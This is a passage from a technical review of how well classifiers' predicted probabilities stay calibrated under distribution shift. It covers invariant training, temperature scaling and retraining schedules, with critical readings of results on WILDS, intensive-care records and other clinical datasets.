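Part of CLOvE's remaining advantage could come from the additional training. The small network learns from 60,000 labelled patches and, unlike isotonic regression, can combine the features in new ways. Training the same network on the same patches without the calibration penalty would separate the effect of the training from that of the penalty, but the comparison doesn't include this control. The ranking of the training methods is also uncertain, because CORAL is ahead of ERM before calibration here but almost 11 points behind it in the results of Koh and colleagues.

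The gains were larger on two other WILDS datasets. In FMoW, the task is to classify land use in satellite images from later years. CLOvE raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.6% to 44.2% for ERM, from 31.3% to 42.2% for IRM and from 31.7% to 40.1% for CORAL. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and accuracy is averaged over comments that mention different demographic groups. CLOvE raised this average from 63.7% to 80.4% for ERM and from 71.7% to 80.1% for GroupDRO. Pooled isotonic regression alone raised it to 77.0% for ERM, and did slightly better than CLOvE for IRM (69.0% against 68.5%).

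All these figures are accuracies. Wald and colleagues measured ECE at the training hospitals but did not report it for the test hospital. Lower ECE at the training hospitals was associated with higher accuracy at the test hospital, but higher accuracy there does not imply good calibration. Top-label ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so a model with 75.8% accuracy and an average confidence of 90% would have an ECE of at least 14 points. This early result supports multi-domain calibration as a way to find more stable classifiers, but it does not show whether a doctor at the fifth hospital could trust the probabilities.

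### Temperature scaling with several source domains

Other researchers have adjusted models after training and measured their calibration directly on unseen domains. Ordinary temperature scaling applies the same temperature T to every case, and a T above 1 makes the predictions less confident. The most likely class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. But the best temperature can differ between domains, so one fitted on the source domains may be wrong for a new one.

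*Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) tests three alternatives that draw on several domains. The set-level version works with whole domains. The two cluster-level versions work with groups of similar images; one uses the temperature of the nearest group, and the other predicts a temperature by regression. Seven tests on DomainNet, a collection of object pictures in different styles, used clip art as the target and two other styles as the source.

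Temperature scaling on the source data did not help on average, with a mean ECE over the seven tests of 12.6 points without calibration and 12.9 with it. The set-level method lowered the mean to 4.8 points, the nearest-group method to 5.1 and the regression to 7.1. A temperature fitted on labelled clip art gave 2.4. Only the nearest-group method beat source-only scaling in all seven tests. In one test, scaling on source data gave an ECE of 10.5 points, the set-level method 11.2 and the regression 14.8, so using more domains can also make calibration worse.

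Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for each case. They first fit a temperature T_k on the labelled data of each domain k. A linear regression then learns to predict these temperatures from the network's internal features Ψ(x):

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\big(\langle \Psi(x_{i,k}),\theta\rangle - \hat T_k\big)^2 .$$

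For a new image, the method uses ⟨Ψ(x), θ̂⟩ as the temperature. It needs domain labels for fitting but not for prediction. If blurred images needed a temperature of 2 and sharp ones a temperature of 1, an image whose features are halfway between the two would get about 1.5.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. ImageNet-C contains photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. RxRx1, another part of WILDS, contains microscope images of cells from different laboratory batches. The task is to recognise which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. GLDv2 contains photographs of landmarks, grouped by the user who supplied them. The table gives the average ECE over unseen domains in percentage points.

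| Dataset and network | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Multi-domain temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| ImageNet-C, ViT-Base | 4.09 | 4.01 | 3.86 |
| RxRx1, ResNet-50 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| RxRx1, DenseNet-121 | 24.49 | 13.08 | 5.38 |
| GLDv2, ResNet-50 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

The improvement is large on RxRx1 and modest on the other two datasets. Some of the remaining error on ImageNet-C is probably sampling noise. With 100 bins and about 10,000 images per domain, a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidences would have an ECE of about 3 points.

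Pooling the results would have hidden much of the miscalibration within single domains. After ordinary temperature scaling, ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.09 points on new images pooled from all the ImageNet-C calibration domains, but an average of 5.80 points when ECE was measured within each domain. Multi-domain scaling lowered that average to 3.84 and barely changed the pooled ECE, which was 1.06.

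Yu and colleagues derive a theoretical bound that favours new domains resembling a mixture of the known ones. In a harder test, they fitted the temperatures on milder corruptions and tested on the most severe. For ResNet-50, the multi-domain method still had the lowest ECE (5.9 points, against 8.0 for ordinary scaling and 11.5 without calibration). For another network, EfficientNet-B1, both methods raised the ECE, from 6.4 points without calibration to 8.3 with multi-domain scaling and 10.5 with ordinary scaling. Slides from a hospital with an unfamiliar stain might be closer to the conditions of this test than to a mixture of slides from known hospitals, but Yu and colleagues did not test Camelyon17.

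Their results still set a high standard for invariant training. On RxRx1, Koh and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 29.9% for ERM, 28.4% for CORAL, 23.0% for GroupDRO and 8.2% for IRM. Multi-domain temperature scaling can give an ERM network far better probabilities without changing its accuracy. An invariant method would have to beat this scaled network, and comparing it with uncalibrated ERM would not show whether it does.

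### Training on filtered images

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report calibration figures for the unseen Camelyon17 hospital in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*. They assume that shifts mostly alter fine detail, such as noise and texture, and that networks become overconfident when they rely on it. They therefore remove fine detail from a random 5% of the images in each pass through the training data. The filter works like strong JPEG compression. It splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strengths of the patterns, which removes most of the fine ones.

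Filtering can make the network underconfident on ordinary images. To prevent this, each training step computes two gradients. The first, g_main, belongs to the classification loss on the mixture of filtered and original images. The second, g_cal, belongs to a soft-bin version of ECE on original images only. If the two gradients conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

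$$g = g_{\mathrm{main}} - \frac{g_{\mathrm{main}}\cdot g_{\mathrm{cal}}}{\lVert g_{\mathrm{cal}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\mathrm{cal}} .$$

For example, if g_main is (2, 1) and g_cal is (−1, 0), the step uses (0, 1). A small enough step in this direction does not increase the calibration loss, apart from second-order effects. The method needs no data from the new hospital and does not use information about which training hospital each image came from.

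The baselines included standard cross-entropy, which corresponds to ERM, and several training methods designed to reduce overconfidence. Label smoothing moves the targets slightly away from 0 and 1. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Dual focal loss, which the new method also uses for classification, weights each case according to the gap between the top class probabilities. The table shows results for DenseNet-121 at the unseen hospital. With two classes, class-wise ECE is the calibration error of the tumour probability.

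| Training method | Accuracy | Top-label ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Class-wise ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.8% | 12.23 | 6.18 | 12.61 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 8.26 | 7.55 | 13.86 |
| Mixup | 88.3% | 2.62 | 2.05 | 10.10 |
| Dual focal loss | 88.0% | 2.74 | 2.12 | 9.96 |

The frequency-aware method has a top-label ECE of 2.36 points, barely better than Mixup or dual focal loss. Its class-wise ECE of 5.71 is little more than half theirs, and this measure is more relevant to a doctor who wants to know the probability of tumour. The two measures differ because errors on the two classes can cancel in top-label ECE, as in the earlier example of a rare disease.

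The lead in top-label ECE is also smaller than the variation between experiments. In a separate comparison of the method's components, the full method had an ECE of 1.14 points on Camelyon17, compared with 2.24 for filtering alone, 2.57 for the gradient correction alone and 1.66 for adding the two losses with a fixed weight. It is unclear how well the filter suits this shift, since a change of stain alters broad areas of colour as well as fine texture.

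Results for other networks were weaker. With three transformer networks, the method's top-label ECE at the unseen hospital was 8.2 to 10.1 points, compared with 16.0 to 18.3 for cross-entropy. The method raised accuracy from 82.7% to 91.5% for Swin-Tiny but lowered it from 82.4% to 76.0% for ViT-Small.

These accuracies are much higher than those of Koh and colleagues, who trained from scratch, because Zhang and colleagues started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues' test set also differs in size, with 78,301 patches. Their cross-entropy result therefore does not measure the calibration of the networks in the earlier tables.

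The experiment did not include IRM, VREx, CORAL or GroupDRO as baselines, so it cannot rank the invariant objectives against ERM. It does show that the choice of loss and data augmentation can greatly improve on standard training at an unseen hospital without any invariance penalty. Koh et al. and Wald et al. trained invariant objectives on Camelyon17 but compared only their accuracy.

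## Intensive care records from later years

A model can lose calibration even at the hospital where it was trained, because treatments, record-keeping and patients change over the years. Guo and colleagues tested whether invariant and robust training protect against such changes. They measured both calibration and ranking in real patients from a later period, so their study bears directly on the choice between these objectives and ERM.

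### Four periods at one hospital

The records come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients treated at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To protect privacy, the database alters all dates and gives only the three-year period of each admission, from 2008–2010 to 2017–2019. Guo and colleagues treated each period as an environment. They included adults with intensive care stays of at least four hours and chose one stay at random for each patient, so no patient appears in two periods.

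Four hours after a patient arrived in intensive care, the networks predicted four outcomes: death in hospital within seven days, a stay of more than three further days, the start of invasive ventilation within 24 hours, and sepsis within seven days. The last two tasks left out patients who already had the outcome at four hours. The table shows how common each outcome was.

| Outcome | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 | Expected positives in the 2017–2019 test set |
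|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 7.4% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 109 |
| Long stay | 29.8% | 28.4% | 31.0% | 35.2% | 531 |
| Ventilation | 10.2% | 10.1% | 12.1% | 11.4% | 125 |
| Sepsis | 12.7% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 10.6% | 114 |

Long stays became clearly more common in the last period, while the other three rates stayed within their earlier range. The share of patients recorded as white fell from 75% to 61%, but the mean age stayed at 63 or 64.

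The values in the last column depend on the size of the test set, which contained 15% of the patients from 2017–2019. Three of the outcomes have only slightly more than the recommended minimum of 100 events.

The inputs were diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions, laboratory results, bedside measurements and demographic details. Guo and colleagues turned most of them into yes-or-no features, such as whether a laboratory value fell in the lowest fifth of the training values. They then trained fully connected neural networks on the resulting table, which was mostly zeros.

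### The methods and the calibration measure

Guo and colleagues trained a reference model by ERM on pooled data from 2008–2016 and tested it on data from 2017–2019. They compared it with IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL, MMD and adversarial learning, which used the same training years divided into three periods. They also ran a second version of the matching methods (CORAL, MMD and adversarial learning) that pooled the 2008–2016 patients and matched them to 100, 500, 1,000 or 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019.

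Guo and colleagues used the network settings that suited ERM for every method, then tuned the weight of each method's own penalty on validation patients from 2014–2016, the period closest to the test years. They trained 20 networks for each method and outcome, averaged their performance, and resampled the test patients 10,000 times to obtain 95% intervals. Averaging removes much of the variation between runs that makes results on Camelyon17 hard to interpret. But a hospital would use a single network, whose probabilities could be better or worse than the average.

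Guo and colleagues measured calibration with absolute calibration error, the average distance between each predicted probability p and its value on a fitted logistic curve, σ(a + b logit p).

This measure can detect, for example, the error caused by the rise in long stays. Across 2008–2016, 29.8% of patients had a long stay. If the rise to 35.2% were a pure base-rate shift, it would multiply every patient's odds by 1.28, and predictions of 10%, 30% and 60% would correspond to true rates of 12.4%, 35.4% and 65.7%. A curve with a = 0.25 and b = 1 fits these rates exactly, so the measure would capture the whole error.

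### Old and new training data

Guo and colleagues first measured the size of the shift using ERM alone. They trained networks on data from 2008–2010, tested them on each later period, and compared them with networks trained on the same period as the test patients. The gap was largest for sepsis in 2017–2019, when the earlier networks' AUROC was 0.090 lower (95% interval 0.080 to 0.101). The shift was also relatively large for long stays, but smaller for death and ventilation.

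A change in the base rate cannot explain the result for sepsis, because it would not change the order of the predictions. Either the relation between the records and sepsis changed, or the later patients included types that were rare in the old networks' training data. Guo and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

Extending ERM's training data to 2016 recovered part of the lost performance, raising AUROC in 2017–2019 by up to 0.049 (0.041 to 0.057), depending on the outcome. These networks still had AUROCs up to 0.071 (0.062 to 0.081) lower than those trained on 2017–2019 data, with some exceptions for death and ventilation.

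### Small differences in both directions

The invariant and robust methods performed similarly to ERM when trained on the same years. Across calibration and two measures of ranking, some did significantly better than ERM and others significantly worse, but Guo and colleagues describe all the differences as relatively small. The number of unlabelled patients given to the matching methods made no meaningful difference.

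The isolated improvements are weak evidence for any particular method. Five methods without target data and three methods with four sample sizes each, applied to four outcomes, give 68 comparisons with ERM on each measure. With 95% intervals, three or four would be expected to look significant even if every method were exactly as good as ERM.

The differences in AUROC ranged from −0.003 to 0.050. Guo and colleagues cite this range as evidence that the methods did not improve on ERM, so positive values presumably mean a loss in AUROC. A loss of 0.050 would equal the largest gain from the six additional years of training data.

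### Why the penalties had so little effect

Tuning tended to select small penalty weights, which barely affected training, so the resulting networks should perform much like ERM networks. The choice of validation patients may have favoured small weights, because these patients came from 2014–2016, as did some of the training patients, and validation therefore did not test robustness to an unfamiliar period. But Guo and colleagues also tried larger weights and found no gain in performance, so better tuning alone would probably not have helped.

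Distribution matching should make the distributions of predicted probabilities more alike across periods, but they shifted as much as they did under ERM. For long stays, closer matching would have been harmful anyway, because the average prediction needed to rise from about 30% to 35%.

There were also only three environments, one for each training period. With three environments, the theorem of Wald and colleagues on linear classifiers covers at most one unstable feature, but these records contain many features that could be unstable. The rate of long stays had also varied by less than three percentage points before 2017, so its later change was hard to predict from the training periods.

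### One hundred patients and a 10% threshold

To show what the shift means for doctors, Guo and colleagues imagined 100 consecutive patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and doctors who treat a patient differently if the predicted risk exceeds 10%. The net benefit in the table comes from the published sensitivities and specificities. At this threshold, a false alarm counts as one ninth of a detected case.

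| Training data and method | Test period | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 89 | Missed cases among 11 | Net benefit per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, ERM | 2008–2010 | 65% | 72% | 25 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 2008–2010, ERM | 2017–2019 | 57% | 64% | 32 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 2008–2016, ERM | 2017–2019 | 76% | 68% | 29 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 2008–2016, adversarial, plus 1,500 unlabelled patients | 2017–2019 | 75% | 68% | 28 | 3 | 5.1 |
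| 2017–2019, ERM | 2017–2019 | 61% | 74% | 23 | 4 | 4.1 |

Doctors who relied on the original evaluation would expect 25 false alarms and 4 missed cases. If nobody had updated the model by 2017–2019, they would get 32 false alarms and 5 missed cases. Retraining with ERM on data up to 2016 lowers these to 29 and 3. Adversarial learning gives almost the same result as the retrained ERM model. It has one fewer false alarm only because of rounding, since both have a specificity of 68%.

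The networks trained on 2017–2019 miss more cases than the updated ERM networks but raise fewer false alarms. They flag about 30 of the 100 patients, compared with 37, and their net benefit at this threshold is lower. This may be because they had about 5,000 training patients, less than half as many as the updated networks. The comparison at a fixed threshold also depends on both ranking and calibration. Guo and colleagues note that some systems instead alert doctors to the highest-risk patients, in which case only the ranking matters.

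The study covers a single American hospital, and its three-year periods cannot show whether performance fell gradually or abruptly. The networks were simple by current standards. The baselines did not include ERM with post-hoc recalibration, the natural comparison for long stays, where the base rate changed most. The results give reason not to expect these objectives to produce better probabilities on similar records, but they do not rule out a gain at other hospitals or with other kinds of network.

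### Networks pretrained on patient histories

Another way to make a model last longer is to pretrain it on many patients before it learns any particular outcome. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) did this with records from Stanford's hospitals in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*. Their network, CLMBR, predicts the medical codes of a patient's next day from the preceding days, much as a language model predicts the next word. After pretraining, they froze the network and fitted a logistic regression to its internal features for each outcome. For comparison, they fitted another to ordinary features that record which codes appear in the patient's history. They trained both regressions on admissions from 2009–2012 and tested them on admissions up to 2021.

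Pretraining mostly helped with ranking. For hospital stays of a week or more, the AUROC of the pretrained model fell by an average of 1.3% in the later years, compared with 4.5% for the ordinary model. For transfers to intensive care in 2017–2021, the falls were 3.3% and 8.0%. For readmission within 30 days, however, the pretrained model's AUROC fell more than the ordinary model's (7.3% against 4.4%).

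The pretrained model was better calibrated than the ordinary one in some comparisons and worse in others, and pretraining on more patients had no consistent effect on calibration. On data from 2017–2021, networks of the same design trained directly on each outcome were better calibrated than the pretrained model in predicting long stays and deaths. The largest CLMBR model had 42 million parameters, so these results may not hold for much larger networks.

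### Retraining on a schedule

Hospitals can also update a model regularly as it goes out of date. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. When a child arrives, their model estimates the probability of admission. Adding up the day's probabilities gives a forecast of the beds needed, and the main calibration measure was the average error of this forecast. The table shows results over five simulated years for six of the ten retraining schedules.

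| Retraining | Mean AUROC | Mean bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Retraining every three years gave the same AUROC as weekly retraining but more than twice the bed error. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the larger bed error. Monthly retraining did not differ significantly from weekly retraining on either measure and needed a quarter of the computing.

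The model that was never retrained got much worse towards the end. Between 2019 and 2024 its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799 and its bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. A higher base rate explains only a small part of this, since admissions rose from 19.7% to 20.9% of visits, or about two beds a day. Williams and colleagues found larger changes in how triage priority, the presenting complaint and other features related to admission.

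With 187 visits a day and the weekly model's Brier score of 0.113, chance alone should produce a typical daily error of about 3.7 beds, even with perfect probabilities. The reported errors are often smaller, so they are probably absolute values taken after averaging each week's errors. If so, chance would account for about 1.4 beds, and the weekly model's error of 1.8 beds in 2024 was close to the best possible.

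### When an update does harm

Frequent updates suit the Perth hospital because it sees so many patients. Each month supplies about 5,700 outcomes, enough to estimate the admission rate to within about one percentage point. In the Boston records, the sepsis task has only about 200 patients a month, so the margin of error is more than four points. The sepsis rate in 2017–2019 differed from the rate in 2008–2016 by only 0.6 points, so correcting the base rate monthly would have added far more error than it removed. The rate of long stays rose by 5.4 points, so a correction based on a full year of patients, with a margin of 1.6 points, would have been worthwhile.

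Simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* show the same trade-off. When the event rate stayed constant, every updating method gave a calibration intercept and slope further from ideal than those of a model that was never updated. When the rate drifted, the intercept of the never-updated model moved further from zero at each prediction time. That model's slope stayed within 0.02 of 1 and its ranking was as good as that of the updated models, so correcting the intercept would have been enough.

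Correcting for real drift can also require refitting the calibration slope. *Development and Temporal Validation of a Discharge-Based Administrative Data Risk Model* evaluated a model that predicts readmission after surgery for endometrial cancer. In 2020–2021 the model slightly underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones, and in 2022 its predictions were slightly too high overall. Refitting the intercept and slope brought the calibration curves for both periods close to the diagonal, and the AUROC remained at 0.71.

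Any fixed recalibration schedule has trouble when errors reverse from one period to the next, because correcting for last period's underestimates makes the next period's overestimates worse. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found such reversals in predictions of clicks on online advertisements. In one test, three models underestimated click rates at first and overestimated them three days later. Recalibration on recent data usually helped when a model was miscalibrated, but it sometimes did harm.

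An alternative is to update the model only when monitoring detects a problem. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a system that updates a calibration curve as each outcome becomes known and raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold. The system also identifies recent stable data to use for recalibration. Another system estimates calibration without outcomes, from summaries of new patients such as their average predicted risk. It can react sooner, but it may miss a change in the relation between features and outcome that doesn't alter the predicted risks.

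*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared policies for updating a model over nine yearly windows from 2010 to 2018. Periodic recalibration lowered the average ECE, but the ECE varied more from year to year than it did without updates. A policy that responded to detected drift needed only one retraining and two recalibrations. It cost about 73% less than rolling retraining and kept most of the gain in performance. An intensive care unit could run such a policy with real outcomes, since all four outcomes in the Boston study are known within about a week.

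## Patient records from other hospitals and countries

Moving a model to another hospital changes the patients, their treatment and the way staff record both, often all at once. Validation studies in intensive care have found models that still rank patients usefully at a new site but give them the wrong probabilities.

### Ranking and calibration at a new site

Plečko, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *A framework and analytical exploration for a data-driven update*, built an organ-failure score for patients with suspected infection from records in Boston and Amsterdam. To convert the score into a probability of death, they fitted one logistic regression on Boston patients and another on Amsterdam patients. The Amsterdam version was well calibrated on other Amsterdam patients and in Salzburg, but not in Boston. The Boston version was well calibrated only in Boston. In both versions the predicted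 probability rises with the score, so they rank patients identically and have the same AUROC in Salzburg, 0.704.

Differences in death rates may explain this. The rates were 10.8% in Boston, 26.0% in Amsterdam and 20.6% in Salzburg, although the paper's abstract gives 22.0% for both European hospitals. If the hospitals differed only in their base rates, every patient's odds of death would be 2.9 times as high in Amsterdam as in Boston, and 0.74 times as high in Salzburg as in Amsterdam.

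The average prediction can also be right while individual probabilities are wrong. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) took a network trained on MIMIC-IV, a Boston database, and tested it on eICU, a collection of records from 208 American hospitals. After recalibration, the network's calibration slope was 0.90 to 0.98 in Boston but 0.72 in eICU, so its predictions in eICU were too extreme. Its calibration intercept there was only −0.08, so its average prediction was about right. A gradient-boosting model had a better slope in eICU (0.84) but overestimated risk on average, with an intercept of −0.40.

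Some developers introduce a calibration error during training. In *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their model on batches with equal numbers of deaths and survivors and expected this to improve calibration. In their Boston data 19.1% of patients died, so balancing multiplies the predicted odds of death by 4.2, and a patient with a true risk of 10% would receive a prediction of about 32%. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* attributes its network's initial overestimates to the same practice. Recalibration lowered that network's ECE in Boston from 0.17–0.19 to 0.010–0.015.

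A model's calibration errors can change direction between countries. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income countries. The best had an average calibration slope of 0.85, but the 95% prediction interval for a new country ran from 0.45 to 1.25, so its predictions could be far too extreme in one country and too cautious in another. Another model had an average slope of 0.37 and an interval of 0.24 to 0.51, so making its predictions less extreme by the same correction would probably help in every country.

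### Confounding added to real records

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared eight training methods, including ERM, IRM, VREx, GroupDRO and CORAL, on clinical data. One task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of 30,680 eICU records. The training environments were the Midwest, West and Northeast of the United States, the validation environment was hospitals with no recorded region, and the test environment was the South.

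On the original records there was no gap to close. ERM had an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a network trained on southern patients. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues therefore added confounding in three ways:

- They gave the network a copy of the outcome with some values flipped. The share of wrong values averaged 10%, 30% or 50% across the training regions and differed by 10 percentage points from one region to the next. It was 50% in the validation group and 90% in the South.
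- They added noise to each patient's admission weight. The noise tended to be positive for patients who died and negative for survivors in training, and the reverse in the South.
- They removed patients so that the death rate depended on sex. In the Midwest, for example, 80% of the remaining men and 5% of the remaining women died, against 10% and 50% in the South.

The table gives the AUROC in the South. The first three columns use networks chosen by their performance in the training regions, and the last two use networks chosen on the validation group. "Best alternative" is the highest of the seven results other than ERM's. This choice favours the alternatives, because a developer could not have known which method would do best.

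| Added confounding | ERM | IRM | Best alternative | ERM, validation group | IRM, validation group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.879 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.871 | 0.851 |
| Copy of outcome, 10% wrong | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| Copy of outcome, 30% wrong | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.748 |
| Copy of outcome, 50% wrong | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| Death rate depends on sex, sex hidden | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.769 |
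| Death rate depends on sex, sex given | 0.652 | 0.648 | 0.657 | 0.689 | 0.690 |

The alternatives improved most on ERM where ERM ranked patients worse than chance, but even there their AUROC stayed far below the roughly 0.87 that a network without the false copy achieves. Choosing the ERM network by its performance on the validation group raised its AUROC from 0.305 to 0.678, much more than changing the objective did. The copy carries no information in the validation group, so networks that rely on it perform badly there. A developer would need a similar intermediate environment to get the same benefit.

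The researchers trained models on chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford and tested them on X-rays from Spain, so the shift occurred naturally. No method beat ERM at recognising eight findings jointly. For pneumonia alone, CORAL's AUROC was 0.756 and ERM's was 0.718, but the standard deviation of ERM's AUROC over five runs was 0.053. Two other methods did much worse, at 0.639 and 0.600.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues reported no measure of calibration, although the added confounding must have affected it. Suppose a patient's other features imply a 10% risk of death, and the copy indicates death. If the copy is right 90% of the time in training, ERM learns to predict 50%. In the South, where the copy is right only 10% of the time, the same patient's true risk is 1.2%. A network that ignored the copy would predict 10% for all patients with these other features, which is correct on average.

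Ignoring sex would not fix the calibration in the third design. Removing patients left overall death rates of 32% to 45% in the training regions but 17% in the South, so a network that ignored sex would still overestimate risk in the South.

### Five methods on four intensive care databases

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) studied larger differences between sites. They combined 334,812 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU, Amsterdam and the Swiss database HiRID, and predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. The AUROC of a kidney-injury model trained only in Amsterdam fell by 0.21 when they applied it to eICU. Models trained on three databases together usually did about as well on the fourth as the best single-database model.

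They then compared ERM with five other methods, always training on three databases and testing on the fourth. The five methods were CORAL, VREx, GroupDRO, Fishr and MLDG. Fishr matches the variation of the training gradients across environments, and MLDG repeatedly treats some training environments as if they were new. The table averages the published AUROCs over the four test databases.

| Method | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
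|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.747 |
| CORAL | 0.816 | 0.777 | 0.744 |
| VREx | 0.814 | 0.740 | 0.691 |
| Fishr | 0.744 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| MLDG | 0.821 | 0.773 | 0.737 |
| GroupDRO | 0.825 | 0.798 | 0.740 |

GroupDRO was significantly better than ERM in 2 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. This is weak evidence, because Rockenschaub and colleagues used a threshold of p < 0.1 and tested five methods. VREx produced the largest gain, raising the AUROC for kidney injury in HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754, but it lowered the AUROC for the same task by 0.054 to 0.148 in the other three databases.

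Rockenschaub and colleagues compared the methods only on AUROC, and note that the Brier score might have led to different conclusions. For ordinary training, they also plotted calibration curves after isotonic regression on validation data, and found that models trained on several databases often overestimated risk at the new site. Differences in base rates probably contributed, since kidney injury occurred in 19% of stays in Amsterdam but 37% of stays in the other three databases combined.

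Differing definitions may also have contributed to the sepsis results. In the Boston and Amsterdam data, an infection counted as suspected only if the patient had both antibiotics and a culture of body fluids. HiRID and eICU had too few records of cultures, so antibiotics alone were enough.

A related method, anchor regression, penalises average errors within each database. When the database label serves as the anchor, it minimises

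$$\sum_e \Big[\sum_{i \in e} (r_i - \bar r_e)^2 + \gamma\, n_e\, \bar r_e^{\,2}\Big],$$

where r_i is the outcome minus the prediction for patient i, r̄_e is its average over the n_e patients in database e, and γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. A larger γ pushes the average error towards zero in every training database, which is the counterpart of calibration-in-the-large at each site. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) used the method to predict creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. A version with boosted trees lowered the squared error by about 1% on four unseen databases and by about 3% on one from a children's hospital. For the matching yes-or-no outcome, acute kidney injury, the measure was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). This is the average share of true positives among flagged patients over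 all levels of sensitivity, and like the AUROC it ignores calibration.

### Adversarial and invariant penalties together

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, do report calibration for an invariant method at an unseen hospital. They assume that local practice, such as which tests doctors order, affects the records but not the outcome. Their objective is

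$$\min_\theta\; L_{\mathrm{sup}} + \gamma \sum_{e,e'} \lVert w_e^* - w_{e'}^* \rVert^2 - \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{env}} .$$

L_sup is the ordinary loss, and w*_e is the best linear classifier for hospital e on the network's features. The second term therefore penalises features that need different classifiers at different hospitals, as IRM does. L_env is the loss of a second network that predicts the hospital from the features, as in adversarial learning.

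The models were trained on records from three hospital systems and tested on records from a fourth. They predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and acute deterioration within 48 hours. All the models had the same architecture, with about 40 million parameters. The table shows the results at the fourth system.

| Training | AUROC | AUPRC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
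| Masked pretraining, then fine-tuning | 0.812 | 0.349 | 0.162 | 0.061 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 0.806 | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.066 |
| Supervised, no invariance penalty | 0.819 | 0.361 | 0.158 | 0.055 |
| Both penalties | 0.842 | 0.392 | 0.145 | 0.039 |

The supervised model corresponds to ERM. The invariant model had a 29% lower ECE and a higher AUROC, so its better calibration did not come from vaguer predictions. Its ECE was also slightly lower at the training hospitals, at 0.027 against 0.031. The penalties clearly had an effect, unlike those in the Boston study by Guo and colleagues. A linear classifier identified the hospital 72.1% of the time from the supervised model's features, but only 39.7% from the invariant model's.

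However, the results section does not name the hospital systems, and the tables give no intervals. Zhang and Li held out only one system, so the gain could depend on which one it was. They could have tested on each of the four in turn. Removing the adversarial term lowered the AUROC to 0.831, and removing the other penalty lowered it to 0.834. Zhang and Li give no ECE or Brier score for these reduced versions, so it is unclear which penalty improved calibration.

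The published values are also hard to reconcile. If the scores of positive and negative patients follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.819 and an AUPRC of 0.361 imply a base rate of about 9%. Predicting 9% for everyone would then give a Brier score of 0.082, about half the supervised model's 0.158. If the ECE of 0.055 was computed for the outcome's probability, miscalibration could add at most 0.055 to the Brier score, too little to explain the difference. Unusually shaped score distributions, top-label ECE or a reporting error might explain it.

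Zhang and Li describe the adversarial term as making the features independent of the hospital among patients with the same outcome. But the second network receives only the features, so the term pushes towards marginal invariance, which penalises useful predictors when base rates differ between hospitals. The theory's assumption that practice does not affect the outcome is also doubtful for readmission, which depends partly on when a hospital discharges its patients.

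### Gut bacteria from ten countries

In *CRC-TrustBench*, Zhang, Cidan and colleagues (2026) predicted colorectal cancer from the gut bacteria of 897 patients and 1,056 healthy people across 15 studies and 10 countries. The studies differed enough that a classifier could identify a sample's study from its bacteria fairly well. LightGBM, a gradient-boosting model, had an AUROC of 0.874 on a random split of the samples, 0.827 on average when they held out a study, and 0.821 when they held out a country.

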